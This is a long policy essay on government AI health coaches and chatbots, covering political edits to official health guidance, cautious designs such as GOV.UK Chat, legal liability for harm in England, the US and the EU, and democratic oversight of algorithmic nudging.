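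The claim about autism and vaccines added to the CDC's website is false. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* cites more than 40 high-quality studies of the supposed link, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. CDC officials told CBS that political appointees at the health department wrote the change and had an employee in the acting director's office make it, without consulting the agency's specialists. Kennedy later said he had personally ordered it.

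The department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, defended the new text by saying that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations". No study could do that, because showing that autism is no more common among vaccinated children doesn't prove that no child was ever affected. By Nixon's standard, no statement that a medicine or food doesn't cause a disease would count as evidence-based.

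A chatbot could quickly spread a change to the CDC's health advice, without anyone altering its software or asking a supplier for anything. If an official edited a page in the evening, the chatbot could repeat the new claim to parents the next morning and truthfully cite the CDC as its source.

A chatbot could also remove the signs that something was wrong with the guidance. The CDC page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk. KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism* explains that a note at the bottom attributes the heading to an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote had helped Kennedy become health secretary. Anyone reading the whole page can see that it contradicts itself and suspect a political quarrel. A two-sentence chatbot answer might repeat only the heading or only the claim beneath it, and either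 would look like the agency's settled view.

A government AI that draws on many websites is harder to steer for a while, because rewriting 29,000 sites takes longer than rewriting one. America.gov could contradict Trump on inflation because government statisticians had published the price index, and on climate because federal science pages still attributed recent warming mainly to human emissions. When the CDC changed its autism page, other federal health pages on the subject stayed the same, at least at first.

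But an administration has years to work through the rest. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August 2026 officials were carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines. Trump had publicly blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, although Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link. As agencies revise their advice to match such orders, a chatbot that follows official sources will become less reliable.

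### What an election settles

Supporters of the administration could reply that voters elected a president, who appointed Kennedy with the Senate's approval, and that nobody elected the CDC's scientists. They could add that elected officials should decide any official advice that influences what millions of people eat, because voters who dislike the advice can choose someone else at the next election but can't vote out an expert committee.

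The dispute over the dietary guidelines gives this argument some support. An independent advisory committee had reviewed the evidence and published a report, and the Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee invited public comments on it for two months. According to CSPI, a food and health campaign group, the administration rejected more than half of the committee's recommendations and relied on a new report of its own. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* reports that the administration's "primary concern" was the committee's use of a "health equity lens", which meant considering people's race, culture and income.

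How much a guideline should aim to reduce inequality is partly a political question, and so is how much weight it should give to the cost of food or the pleasure of eating it. Nutritionists have no special authority on these points, just as an expert on exercise can't tell Farah how much her sleep should matter to her. An elected government may reasonably give equity less weight than a committee did, but it can't ignore evidence that people on low incomes are unable to follow a piece of advice, because that affects whether the advice will work.

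Winning an election doesn't settle factual questions either, such as how much protein prevents deficiency. According to the administration's own scientific report, American adults eat about one gram of protein per kilogram of body weight a day on average, and deficiency is rare. Officials may still want to encourage people to eat more protein. But RealFood.gov presented this as "ending the war on protein", which could easily make people who already eat plenty think they aren't getting enough.

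Governments already have statisticians measure inflation and ministers decide what to do about it. A minister who dislikes the published figure can dispute it in a speech but shouldn't be able to change it. Health advice could follow the same rule, with scientists stating what the evidence shows and ministers deciding what to recommend. If Kennedy disagrees with the CDC's scientists about vaccines, he can publish a statement under his own name. Putting his opinion on their page gives it authority from their work.

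The line won't always be clear, because deciding when evidence is strong enough to act on takes judgement, and scientists have political views and sometimes commercial ties. The administration said it wanted guidance "free from ideological bias, institutional conflicts, or predetermined conclusions", which is a fair demand of any committee. In CSPI's *Health and science professionals question scientific basis of 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*, science director Aviva Musicus replies that most of the new report's authors had ties to the meat, dairy or supplement industries.

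CSPI campaigns on these issues, so its account of its opponents calls for some caution. But the American Society for Nutrition's *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* supports limits on added sugar and highly processed food, yet still objects to the way the administration set aside the established review and warns that this will damage confidence in the guidelines. People can agree with official advice and still want to know that different evidence would have changed it.

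Scientific independence matters more when a chatbot delivers the advice. Listeners can recognise a health secretary's speech as political and discount it if they support the other party. A chatbot's answer about vaccines has no obvious speaker, and the chatbot gives it in the same neutral tone it uses for a passport office's opening hours.

### More cautious designs

Singapore and Britain both run systems that give officials tighter control over the wording or content, but each system lacks something that RealFood.gov or America.gov offers.

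| System | Who or what writes the words | Where the content comes from | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealFood.gov's link | Grok, on xAI's instructions | Whatever Grok draws on | Official control of the advice |
| America.gov | Gemini and Grok | Federal websites | Protection if officials rewrite a page |
| Singapore's NudgeRank | Health Promotion Board staff | A library of approved messages | Replies to people's questions |
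| GOV.UK Chat | Anthropic's Claude | Published British guidance | Personal advice |

Singapore's library of staff-written messages is small enough for officials to check, and the supplier can't reword them. If the Board published every version of the library, anyone could see what it had added or removed.

The drawback is that nobody can ask a question. If Farah wants to know whether a brisk walk is wise after a 12-hour shift, the system can send her only what staff thought to write in advance. They could write more messages, but a library with an answer for everyone would soon be too long to check.

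GOV.UK Chat, built by the Government Digital Service, answers questions in the British government's main app using about 80,000 pages of official guidance. It links to the original pages and, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), "does not attempt to provide advice". It also filters out personal information that users type in. Before the launch, the Government Digital Service had security experts look for weaknesses. The experts included staff of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

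This caution doesn't prevent mistakes. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reports a claimed accuracy of 90 per cent in tests. People asked the service more than 15,000 questions in its first weeks, and the Government Digital Service said performance matched its pilot. If one answer in ten was wrong, people received about 1,500 wrong answers. Most questions were about tax, driving and benefits, where a mistake can cost money. A similar error rate would be much harder to accept in advice to someone with chest pain.

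The British service has also shown that a government can change its supplier. It began with the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. The government owns the guidance, so the content could stay the same when the model changed. Officials still need to test each new model, but a government that keeps its own test questions can do this fairly cheaply and negotiate contracts from a stronger position.

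Both designs reduce the risk from suppliers, but neither would stop a minister who was determined to mislead people. Singapore's message writers work for the state, and GOV.UK Chat would repeat false information if the official pages contained it. Protection against political interference has to come from whoever decides what the official guidance contains.

England's planned AI Health Coach can't just copy GOV.UK Chat, because a coach has to give advice and GOV.UK Chat doesn't. It could combine the two approaches by separating health claims from everything else. The coach could write a plan around Farah's night shifts in its own words, but take exercise targets, statements about risk and safety warnings word for word from text approved by named clinicians. Its conversation would be stiffer, and it would sometimes have to tell her that it had no approved answer. But officials would know exactly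 what it was telling people about their health, and anyone else could find out by asking to see the text.

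## Who answers when the advice harms someone?

Advice can hurt someone it doesn't suit, even when clinicians have approved every word. A target of 10,000 steps does most adults no harm, but it can worsen anorexia, and a prompt to exercise harder can endanger someone with an undiagnosed heart condition. Reassurance can also do harm if a woman with chest pain hears that she has probably pulled a muscle and waits until morning to see a doctor.

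### Ordinary advice, wrong reader

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people worried about their eating. Researchers had written its replies in advance. In a randomised trial of about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

In May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that the chatbot Tessa had encouraged her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. The charity withdrew it within days. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI the year before, so the public was using a different version from the one tested in the trial. Cass said its contract covered the change, and the charity said nobody had told it about the change.

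A doctor might give the same advice to an overweight patient. It was dangerous here because the people who came to Tessa had eating disorders, and the charity's name made the advice look safe for them.

England's health department knew of this risk before the Wolverhampton trial. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluating a financial incentives scheme intervention to promote healthy eating* (2023), warned that the app might not suit anyone who had ever had an eating disorder, and told people who were unsure to ask a GP. The researchers gave these people a link to more information and let them decide, rather than screening them out. If one in fifty of the 28,665 people who enrolled had had an eating disorder, the warning applied to about 570 of them. A warning is easy to give and will protect some people, but it is a weak safeguard against an illness that can make a strict diet and exercise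 plan more attractive.

False reassurance comes partly from how people and AI models converse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), an Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

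On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details, and the models offered several possibilities without making clear which mattered. Newer models would probably do better, but a ministry still has to watch ordinary people use its coach to learn how safe it is, because testing the model alone on a medical exam won't show that.

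### A target that keeps rising

Anna, a hypothetical user, had anorexia at 17 and recovered. At 25 she downloads her government's coaching app. The sign-up form asks whether any health condition makes exercise unsafe for her, and she ticks "no" because she is well. The app starts her at 8,000 steps a day and raises the target by 10 per cent after every week in which she meets it. After ten weeks the target is:

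8,000 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 20,750 steps a day

Anna meets every target, but she also starts eating less, and a month later she is in hospital. Whether anyone owes her compensation depends heavily on where she lives.

### England: worse off than with no app at all

An English court would ask whether the app made Anna worse off or merely failed to protect her. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, Leggatt and Burrows (2024) explain the difference in a case about black ice. Police officers attended a crash, put out a warning sign, then took it away and left. Less than half an hour later, another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both men.

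The Supreme Court rejected the claim by Tindall's widow, although it called the officers' conduct a serious dereliction of their public duty. Public bodies are liable for negligence on the same principles as private people, who generally have no duty to rescue strangers. A court decides whether a body made things worse by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the body had done nothing.

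That comparison helps Anna, because without the app nobody would have set her a target of 20,000 steps, but it would not help someone who relapsed for other reasons while the app failed to notice. In *Poole Borough Council (Respondent) v GN* (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a public body owes no duty of care merely because it has legal powers it could use to help. The council had assigned social workers to two children whose neighbours harassed and attacked the family, but the family had not entrusted its safety to the council. A ministry that told users it would watch for danger signs might well take on a duty of care, which unfortunately gives ministries a reason not to make that promise.

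The woman with chest pain may have the strongest claim in England. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury to expect a wait of four to five hours, though a nurse should have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, his condition worsened at his mother's home, and he suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable even though the receptionist had no medical training.

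The trust should probably still have been liable if a chatbot had given Darnley the same answer. But Darnley had already booked in as a patient, while someone using a public app may have no such relationship with the ministry. They would have to rely on the broader principle Leggatt and Burrows take from the case, that giving out misleading information can make matters worse if physical injury is a foreseeable result.

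Anna would next have to show that somebody was careless. Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how existing law applies to AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group. The statement is guidance and doesn't bind judges. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement rules out treating software like an employee whose mistakes the employer must pay for, because an AI system is not a legal person. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that when a chatbot makes a false statement, a court should look for carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing and deployment.

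The same approach would suit Anna's case. She could point out that the target had no upper limit and that the form never mentioned eating disorders. The Wolverhampton warning would help her because it shows that a government department had foreseen this kind of harm in a similar app. The ministry would reply that it asked about her health and she ticked "no". A court might accept that as a complete defence, or it might reduce her damages because she was partly to blame.

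Anna's claim is most likely to fail on causation. Eating disorders often return without any app, so she would need medical evidence that the rising target probably played a real part in her relapse. The app has a dated record of every target and every step, which gives her an advantage over most claimants.

The position changes if a hospital gives her the app. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, which means they can't pass responsibility to the supplier. If the hospital also has her old records, it could hardly blame her for not mentioning the anorexia.

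English law makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of fault, but the taskforce concludes that this rule usually covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Anna's app is pure software, so she probably couldn't rely on the rule. The Law Commission is reviewing the law in this area.

### The United States: two exceptions that work together

Until 1946, people injured by a federal employee's negligence usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill compensating them. The Federal Tort Claims Act now lets them sue. Anna would have to show that a federal employee was negligent in circumstances where a private person would be liable (Contino and Kuersten, 2023, *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*). She would have to take her claim to the agency first, and a judge would normally try the case without a jury.

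The Act doesn't cover the negligence of independent contractors. If a company ran the app for the government, Anna would have to sue the company. Likewise, a visitor to RealFood.gov harmed by one of Grok's unsuitable answers would probably have to sue xAI. Contractors can sometimes share the government's protection, but courts have mostly allowed this for military work, and only where the government required the harmful act.

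If federal staff did run Anna's app, the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* would bar claims based on a "discretionary function", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Courts apply this exception when an employee had a choice to make and that kind of choice involves public policy. Deciding how many health questions to ask probably qualifies, because more questions would make the app safer but put some people off using it. Contino and Kuersten note that courts have often applied the exception to government decisions about whether to warn people of toxins.

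Anna would have a much stronger case if she could show that staff had broken a binding rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States*, a claimant could sue over a vaccine that had allegedly given him polio because he claimed the government had licensed it without the test data that federal law required. Officials have no discretion to ignore such a requirement. If federal policy capped step targets at 12,000 and staff left out the cap, Anna could make the same argument. Without a written rule, she probably couldn't get past the exception, so an agency is better protected from lawsuits if it sets no safety rules than if it sets them and fails to follow them.

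Another exception bars claims "arising out of" misrepresentation, including careless misstatements. The Ninth Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, applied it when staff at a federally funded clinic had wrongly told a pharmacy that a woman was not their patient. In a case about exposure to health hazards, the Ninth Circuit (2024) notes that the trial judge had warned the plaintiffs that the exception would probably bar at least part of their claims.

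The exception doesn't cover every case in which somebody said something wrong. In *Block v. Neal*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a homeowner sue over how negligently officials had supervised the construction of her house, because her claim did not depend on what they had told her. Alexi's *Does the exception to the tort of misrepresentation or deceit apply* quotes a later ruling that discusses a patient whose surgeon failed to warn him of certain risks. The patient could also sue, because his claim was for ordinary medical negligence.

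Anna could therefore argue that her complaint is about a badly run service, since a step target is an instruction and not a false statement. But the more she blames the design of the service, the more likely the government is to defend that design as policy. The woman with chest pain would have more difficulty, because her complaint is that the government told her something untrue. That could defeat her claim in the United States, although the same facts would give her a strong one in England.

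### The European Union: no need to prove fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took every care. Anna would have to prove that the app was less safe than people were entitled to expect and that this defect caused her harm, which could include medically recognised psychological harm.

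The directive also makes it easier for Anna to prove her case. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once Anna has shown that it is likely. Judges must also consider the needs of the people a product is meant for. An app meant for all adults will certainly have some users with a history of anorexia, so its maker could hardly say that it didn't expect a user like Anna.

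The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, and health advice delivered by software is partly both. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A fixed health tip in an app looks much like that column. Anna's target is different, because the software calculated it from her data and kept raising it. She seems to have the better argument, but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

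It is also uncertain whether she could use the directive against a ministry. The directive covers a free app only if the maker supplies it as part of a commercial activity, which a government offering a public service might not be doing. She would have an easier claim against a company that sold the software to the ministry. Older apps stay under the previous rules unless their makers substantially modify them. This would include the first version of Greece's MyHealth Agent, though it answers questions and doesn't set targets.

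If the directive doesn't apply, Anna has to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made this easier by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reports that the Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. The AI Act doesn't cover compensation between private parties. The EU has therefore done more to help people sue companies than to help them sue ministries.

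| | Where Anna's claim is most likely to fail | False reassurance about chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| England | Proving that the target contributed to her relapse | Stronger, because of the Darnley case |
| United States | The exception for policy discretion | Weaker, because of the misrepresentation exception |
| EU, against the software company | Proving causation, unless the court presumes it | Uncertain, because the answer may count as mere information |
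| EU, against the ministry | Showing commercial supply or, under national law, fault | Depends mainly on national law |

### How far the Air Canada ruling reaches

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website said passengers couldn't claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said.

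In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission", reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

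The same reasoning fits a ministry. Someone who gets advice from an official coach shouldn't have to look for a page that contradicts it. But Rivers was deciding a small claim for a British Columbia tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service, and it never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

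Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care, it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and the financial loss was easy to calculate. Rivers did not hold that an organisation must pay for everything its chatbot gets wrong. It is much harder to trace a relapse of anorexia to an app than an overpaid fare to a chatbot.

English law may lead to a similar result. According to Slaughter and May, a court would probably treat the statements of a chatbot on a business's website as the business's own. But someone who passes on what they describe as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. A ministry should tell people that they are talking to software, and it would be perverse if doing so protected it from claims. The ministry could avoid this by stating that the advice is AI-generated and that the ministry takes responsibility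 for it.

### Medical device or wellness tool?

Regulators can catch some dangerous products before anyone is hurt, but device regulators have little power over an AI lifestyle coach unless it counts as a medical device. Whether it does depends mostly on what the maker says it is for.

| | Usually not a medical device | Usually a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Low-risk software that encourages a healthy lifestyle | Software meant to diagnose or treat a disease |
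| Britain | Fitness and general wellbeing apps | Software meant to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat a disease |
| European Union | Software for lifestyle and wellbeing purposes | As in Britain, and also software meant to predict disease |

Under wellness guidance it revised in January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't enforce its device rules against low-risk products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, as long as the link is well accepted. An app may therefore tell people that walking helps reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The guidance has long listed claims to treat eating disorders such as anorexia as an example of going beyond wellness. So an app would be regulated as a device if it promised to treat Anna's anorexia, but generally not just because it could bring the anorexia back.

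Regulators have good reason to treat wellness products lightly, since requiring clinical trials and formal approval for every step counter would cost a great deal and prevent very little harm. But risk also depends on the user, and a coach that is safe for most people may be dangerous for some. A coach that suggests an evening walk is a wellness tool, but if it reads a patient's blood sugar and changes their plan to prevent diabetes, it is probably a medical device in Britain and the EU. The Saudi coach, which offers personalised medical guidance based on people's records, would probably be one too if it operated there.

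Ministries have an incentive to describe the same app in two ways. They justify the spending by saying the app prevents disease, but calling it a wellbeing tool keeps it away from the device regulator. The choice also affects people like Anna, because the maker has fewer binding safety rules to follow if the app isn't a device. An American claimant then has less chance of finding a rule that officials broke, and a European claimant is less likely to benefit from the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules.

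### "You take full responsibility"

The Health Promotion Board's terms for Healthy 365 leave most of the risk with the user. Users fill in a health questionnaire when they sign up, must keep it up to date, and are "fully responsible" for what they declare. They must also judge whether they are fit enough before joining any programme. The Board provides the app "as is", with no promise that its information is accurate or suitable.

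One clause prohibits people from using the app if doing so "might pose any health risk". Anna would have broken that rule without knowing it, and so would almost anyone the app harmed. Users also accept full responsibility for the "health, life and well-being" of themselves and their families, including unborn children.

The terms describe the app's advice inconsistently. According to the introduction, AI may personalise recommendations and notifications, and the results may contain errors. But the liability section calls the health information general and "not specific to any person". That description is hard to apply to a message that software picked for one user because of her age, weight and step count.

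Another clause excludes liability for losses even when the Board or its staff were negligent, but adds "to the extent limited by law". One such limit is Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, which prevents businesses and public authorities from using contract terms to escape liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. If the Board carelessly injured Anna, the clause would probably not protect it.

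Few users will know that. Someone who reads that the Board "shall not be responsible" may reasonably conclude that complaining is pointless. British companies often state in their terms that nothing in them limits liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The Board could do the same without losing any protection the law allows.

Anyone who still wants to sue must first notify the Board in writing, negotiate for 30 days and then go to mediation. These steps are sensible for a dispute about missing vouchers, since a lawsuit would cost far more than the vouchers are worth. They suit a serious injury less well, because the user may be ill and the Board holds most of the evidence.

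### Harms that nobody can prove

Some harms are real but impossible to prove in any one case. Suppose a million people use an app, and 1,000 of them would have a heart attack in a given year anyway. The app's prompts to exercise harder cause 20 more. Doctors can't tell which 20, so for each of the 1,020 patients the chance that the app was responsible is:

20 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 2 per cent

In an ordinary negligence case, a claimant must show a chance above 50 per cent that the defendant's fault caused the injury. All 1,020 claims would fail, although the app harmed 20 people. A claimant relying solely on statistics could win only if the app had more than doubled the risk. Courts sometimes relax this rule, most famously for people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, but they have been reluctant to extend the exceptions.

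If the same app also prevented 50 heart attacks, it would do more good than harm, and the ministry would be right to keep it. But the 20 people it harmed would still have suffered for everyone else's benefit.

Monitoring can't easily detect harms this small. If the ministry sent prompts to a random half of its users, it would expect 510 heart attacks a year in that half and 500 in the other. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 30 or more, so the ministry would need about 40 years to distinguish the effect from luck.

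A ministry would learn more from signs that appear early and often, such as dizziness during exercise, weight falling while steps rise, and targets far above the user's starting point. But searching users' records for eating disorders would mean inferring mental illness in people who signed up for a step counter, and the software would wrongly flag many healthy runners. A simple limit avoids this problem. If targets were capped at 12,000 steps, Anna's would have stopped rising in the fifth week without anyone having to infer anything about her.

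Incident reports are better at revealing rare but striking failures. Maxwell's report was enough to get Tessa taken offline. Makers of medical devices generally have to tell regulators about serious incidents, and Britain's Yellow Card scheme also takes reports about devices from the public. Makers of lifestyle coaches that aren't medical devices usually don't have this duty, but a ministry could still put a "this advice harmed me" button in the app and have a clinician read each report. These reports would miss most of the 20 heart attacks, because people rarely connect a heart attack with a notification.

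An ombudsman can deal with complaints too small for a court. In Britain the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates poor administration by government departments and poor service by the NHS. It charges nothing and can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in how the service works. If Anna had warned the ministry about her target and got no reply, the ombudsman could criticise that failure without deciding what caused her relapse. But it can't force a department to pay, and complaints about departments have to go through an MP. Singapore has no general ombudsman, so a Healthy 365 user would have to rely on the Board, an MP or the courts.

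No-fault compensation would do more for people with serious injuries. Many governments pay people whom vaccines have badly harmed, whether or not anyone was careless. The reasoning is that the state urges everyone to accept a small risk for the common good, so everyone should help the few who suffer. This reasoning can also apply to an app that urges a million people to exercise, although exercise mainly benefits the person taking the risk, while vaccination often protects others too.

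Vaccine schemes also show the difficulty of deciding who qualifies. Britain pays £120,000, but only to people it judges at least 60 per cent disabled, so someone with a serious but lesser disability gets nothing. Claimants still have to show that the vaccine probably caused the disability. The main American programme makes this easier with a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause.

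A ministry could draw up a similar table for its coach. It might list a cardiac arrest during a workout the app set, or hospital treatment for an eating disorder after the app raised someone's target above a safe limit. A ministry using the table would compensate some people who would have fallen ill anyway and miss others whom the app harmed. Those errors are acceptable because the table would spare sick people a lawsuit they would probably lose. People should keep the right to sue, however, because a ministry that could settle every injury for a fixed sum would have less reason to prevent further injuries.

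Singapore ran a scheme of this kind during the Covid-19 pandemic, offering S$225,000 to the families of people who died because of the vaccine and to people the vaccine left with a permanent severe disability. If the government set aside 50 cents a year for each of the roughly 1.1 million people on NudgeRank's list, it would have S$550,000 a year, enough for two such payments and some smaller ones.

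## What would democratic oversight require?

Compensation helps people only after an app has harmed them. To stop a ministry from steering people in ways they would reject, someone outside the ministry must be able to find out what the system is doing and make the ministry change it. Philosophers disagree about how much of this oversight a government owes its citizens.

### From a willingness to explain to a right to govern

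Thaler and Sunstein propose the least demanding requirement. They borrow a publicity principle from the political philosopher John Rawls, which bars a government from adopting a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* quotes their two reasons: a government that adopts such a policy risks embarrassment if the policy comes to light, and it fails to respect its citizens because it treats them as "tools for its own manipulation".

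The principle helps officials draft messages. An official who would hate to explain on the evening news why the app picks out people who slept badly shouldn't build that feature. But officials who apply the test judge their own messages, and a ministry can sincerely believe that it could defend a message without ever having to do so.

In *The Power to Nudge* (2017), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that citizens must have actual control over the government's power to nudge them. He starts from republicanism, the theory that people are unfree whenever someone has power over them that they don't control, even if that person never uses it. Suppose you want to eat less sugar, so you give your partner the key to the candy cabinet on condition that you can have it back at a day's notice. Your partner can now interfere with what you eat, but you are still in charge. If you couldn't get the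 key back, you wouldn't be free, even though you had agreed to hand it over.

Critics of nudging argue that citizens can't take back the power to nudge, because people can control a power only if they can see it, and nudges are too hard to see. Schmidt replies that most regulation is hard to see too. Car buyers rarely notice the safety rules that shaped their car, but they could look them up. He thinks nudging needs to meet the same standard, and adopts Bovens's test that a watchful person should be able to spot a nudge with reasonable effort. Citizens then control the policy through elections, courts, regulators and campaign groups. They needn't act all the time, as long as they can step in.

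Schmidt argues for more public nudging because companies already nudge people without democratic control. Colour-coded food labels, for example, can counteract packaging that makes sugary products look healthy. The argument is good for labels but weaker for lifestyle apps. If a delivery company tempts someone with a pizza at midnight, a step reminder from a government app the next day adds another notification without limiting the company's power.

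The comparison with car safety also fails for personalised nudges, because Farah can't look up why the software chose her message. Andrić and Kasirzadeh (2023) explain why this matters in *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy*, where they discuss research by Ben Collier and colleagues on the British government's targeted advertising. In one campaign, the Home Office used Amazon purchase data to send fire-safety messages through smart speakers to people who had recently bought candles.

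The government never published a full list of such campaigns. Most of what outsiders know comes from entries that advertising agencies submitted for industry awards. Usually only the targets see a targeted advert, so journalists and opposition politicians may never learn that it exists.

Andrić and Kasirzadeh think this practice damages transparency, privacy and equality. They use a framework by Züger and Asghari to argue that governments should justify each campaign publicly, avoid discrimination, design it with the people it affects, protect their data and let outsiders check the system. They also want an independent body of experts, because otherwise the public would have to take the government's word that it was complying.

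The philosopher Seth Lazar sets the most demanding standard in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He argues that anyone who governs others must justify what the power is for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. The people governed should have a hand in writing the rules, see how the rules work, get consistent treatment, and be able to hold the powerful to account and resist them. The right to govern must come from the community itself, through democratic procedures. Lazar uses Facebook's Oversight Board to show that careful procedures don't supply this right. The Board often reaches reasonable decisions, but it has no authority to govern because Facebook created it.

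Lazar also points out that law has some of these virtues by accident. A speed limit works only if drivers know about it, so the government has to announce it, and anyone who hears the announcement can object. Software can steer people who don't know what rule it follows, so a government that uses it has to choose to make its rules public.

Lazar defines governing as settling and enforcing the norms of a community, and he includes Yeung's hypernudges among the methods. A daily step reminder that Farah can swipe away is a very weak case of governing. But a ministry that decides what a million people should aim for each day is setting a norm, even if it can't enforce it.

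### Where they conflict

Andrić and Kasirzadeh want informed consent from everyone whose data a campaign uses. Schmidt thinks people can be free under a policy they never consented to, as long as they share control of it. Both can be right about different decisions. Farah should decide whether the app may use her sleep records, and voters should decide whether the ministry runs a sleep programme.

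Lazar and Schmidt disagree about unused power. Suppose a ministry builds a feature that detects low moods but never switches it on. For a republican like Schmidt, the feature already makes citizens less free if they can't control it. Lazar rejects that view of freedom because nobody can remove every possibility of interference. He looks instead at how likely wrongful interference is, but he would still object if the ministry could switch the feature on without answering to anyone.

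They also differ on how much openness is possible. Lazar calls publicity a "forlorn hope" for many systems because even experts can't follow how they work. Experts can't follow the numbers inside NudgeRank either, but the ministry can still say in a sentence what the software predicts, and Farah would learn more from that than from the code.

Lazar's third question poses a problem for the expert body that Andrić and Kasirzadeh propose. If a ministry created the body on its own or the experts appointed themselves, it would have the same defect as Facebook's board, so a legislature has to create it.

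### Seven conditions

These theories can be turned into conditions that an outsider could check:

1. A law names the behaviours that the ministry may target.
2. The ministry publishes its messages and the measure that its software maximises.
3. Independent evaluators test the system, and register their plan beforehand.
4. Scientists control the factual content.
5. Users can leave easily.
6. Users can complain to someone outside the ministry.
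7. The programme ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

These requirements are for tools that use personal data to steer large numbers of people, particularly with messages they didn't request. It would be unreasonable to apply all of them to a leaflet.

Democratic oversight would require a law on nudging, which legislatures can vote on. The Dutch upper house, for example, approved a default of organ donation by 38 votes to 36 (Schmidt 2018, *The power to nudge*). No parliament has time to debate 96 messages, so the law could set limits and leave the wording to staff. It could allow prompts about walking, sleep and smoking, and forbid the software to infer moods. In an emergency, a minister could add a behaviour, but the addition would lapse after six months unless parliament approved it. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) quotes a broader reply to concerns about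 delay, which is that democracy is "cumbersome and messy" but much better than even well-meaning technocrats at discovering what people's interests are.

According to an essay in Law & Liberty, voters are unlikely to provide this oversight because they have little incentive to study policy. This is true of most voters and most policies. Schmidt answers that specialised groups do the studying. An eating-disorder charity, for example, will read a list of exercise prompts even if nobody else does.

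Officials may fear that publishing the messages will stop them from working. Michaelsen (2024) reviewed the wider research in *Transparency and nudging* and found little sign of this, in line with the experiments on defaults. One exception was a study in which disclosure reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 per cent. But Michaelsen warns that in several studies only about half the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure. Some nudges may have still worked after being disclosed because people didn't take the disclosure in.

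That is a reason to publish for charities and journalists as well as users. The ministry should also report how many people in each group received each message. Otherwise, nobody will notice if it sends the harshest ones to the poorest districts. Even if publication weakens a nudge, Schmidt thinks the loss may well be worth accepting.

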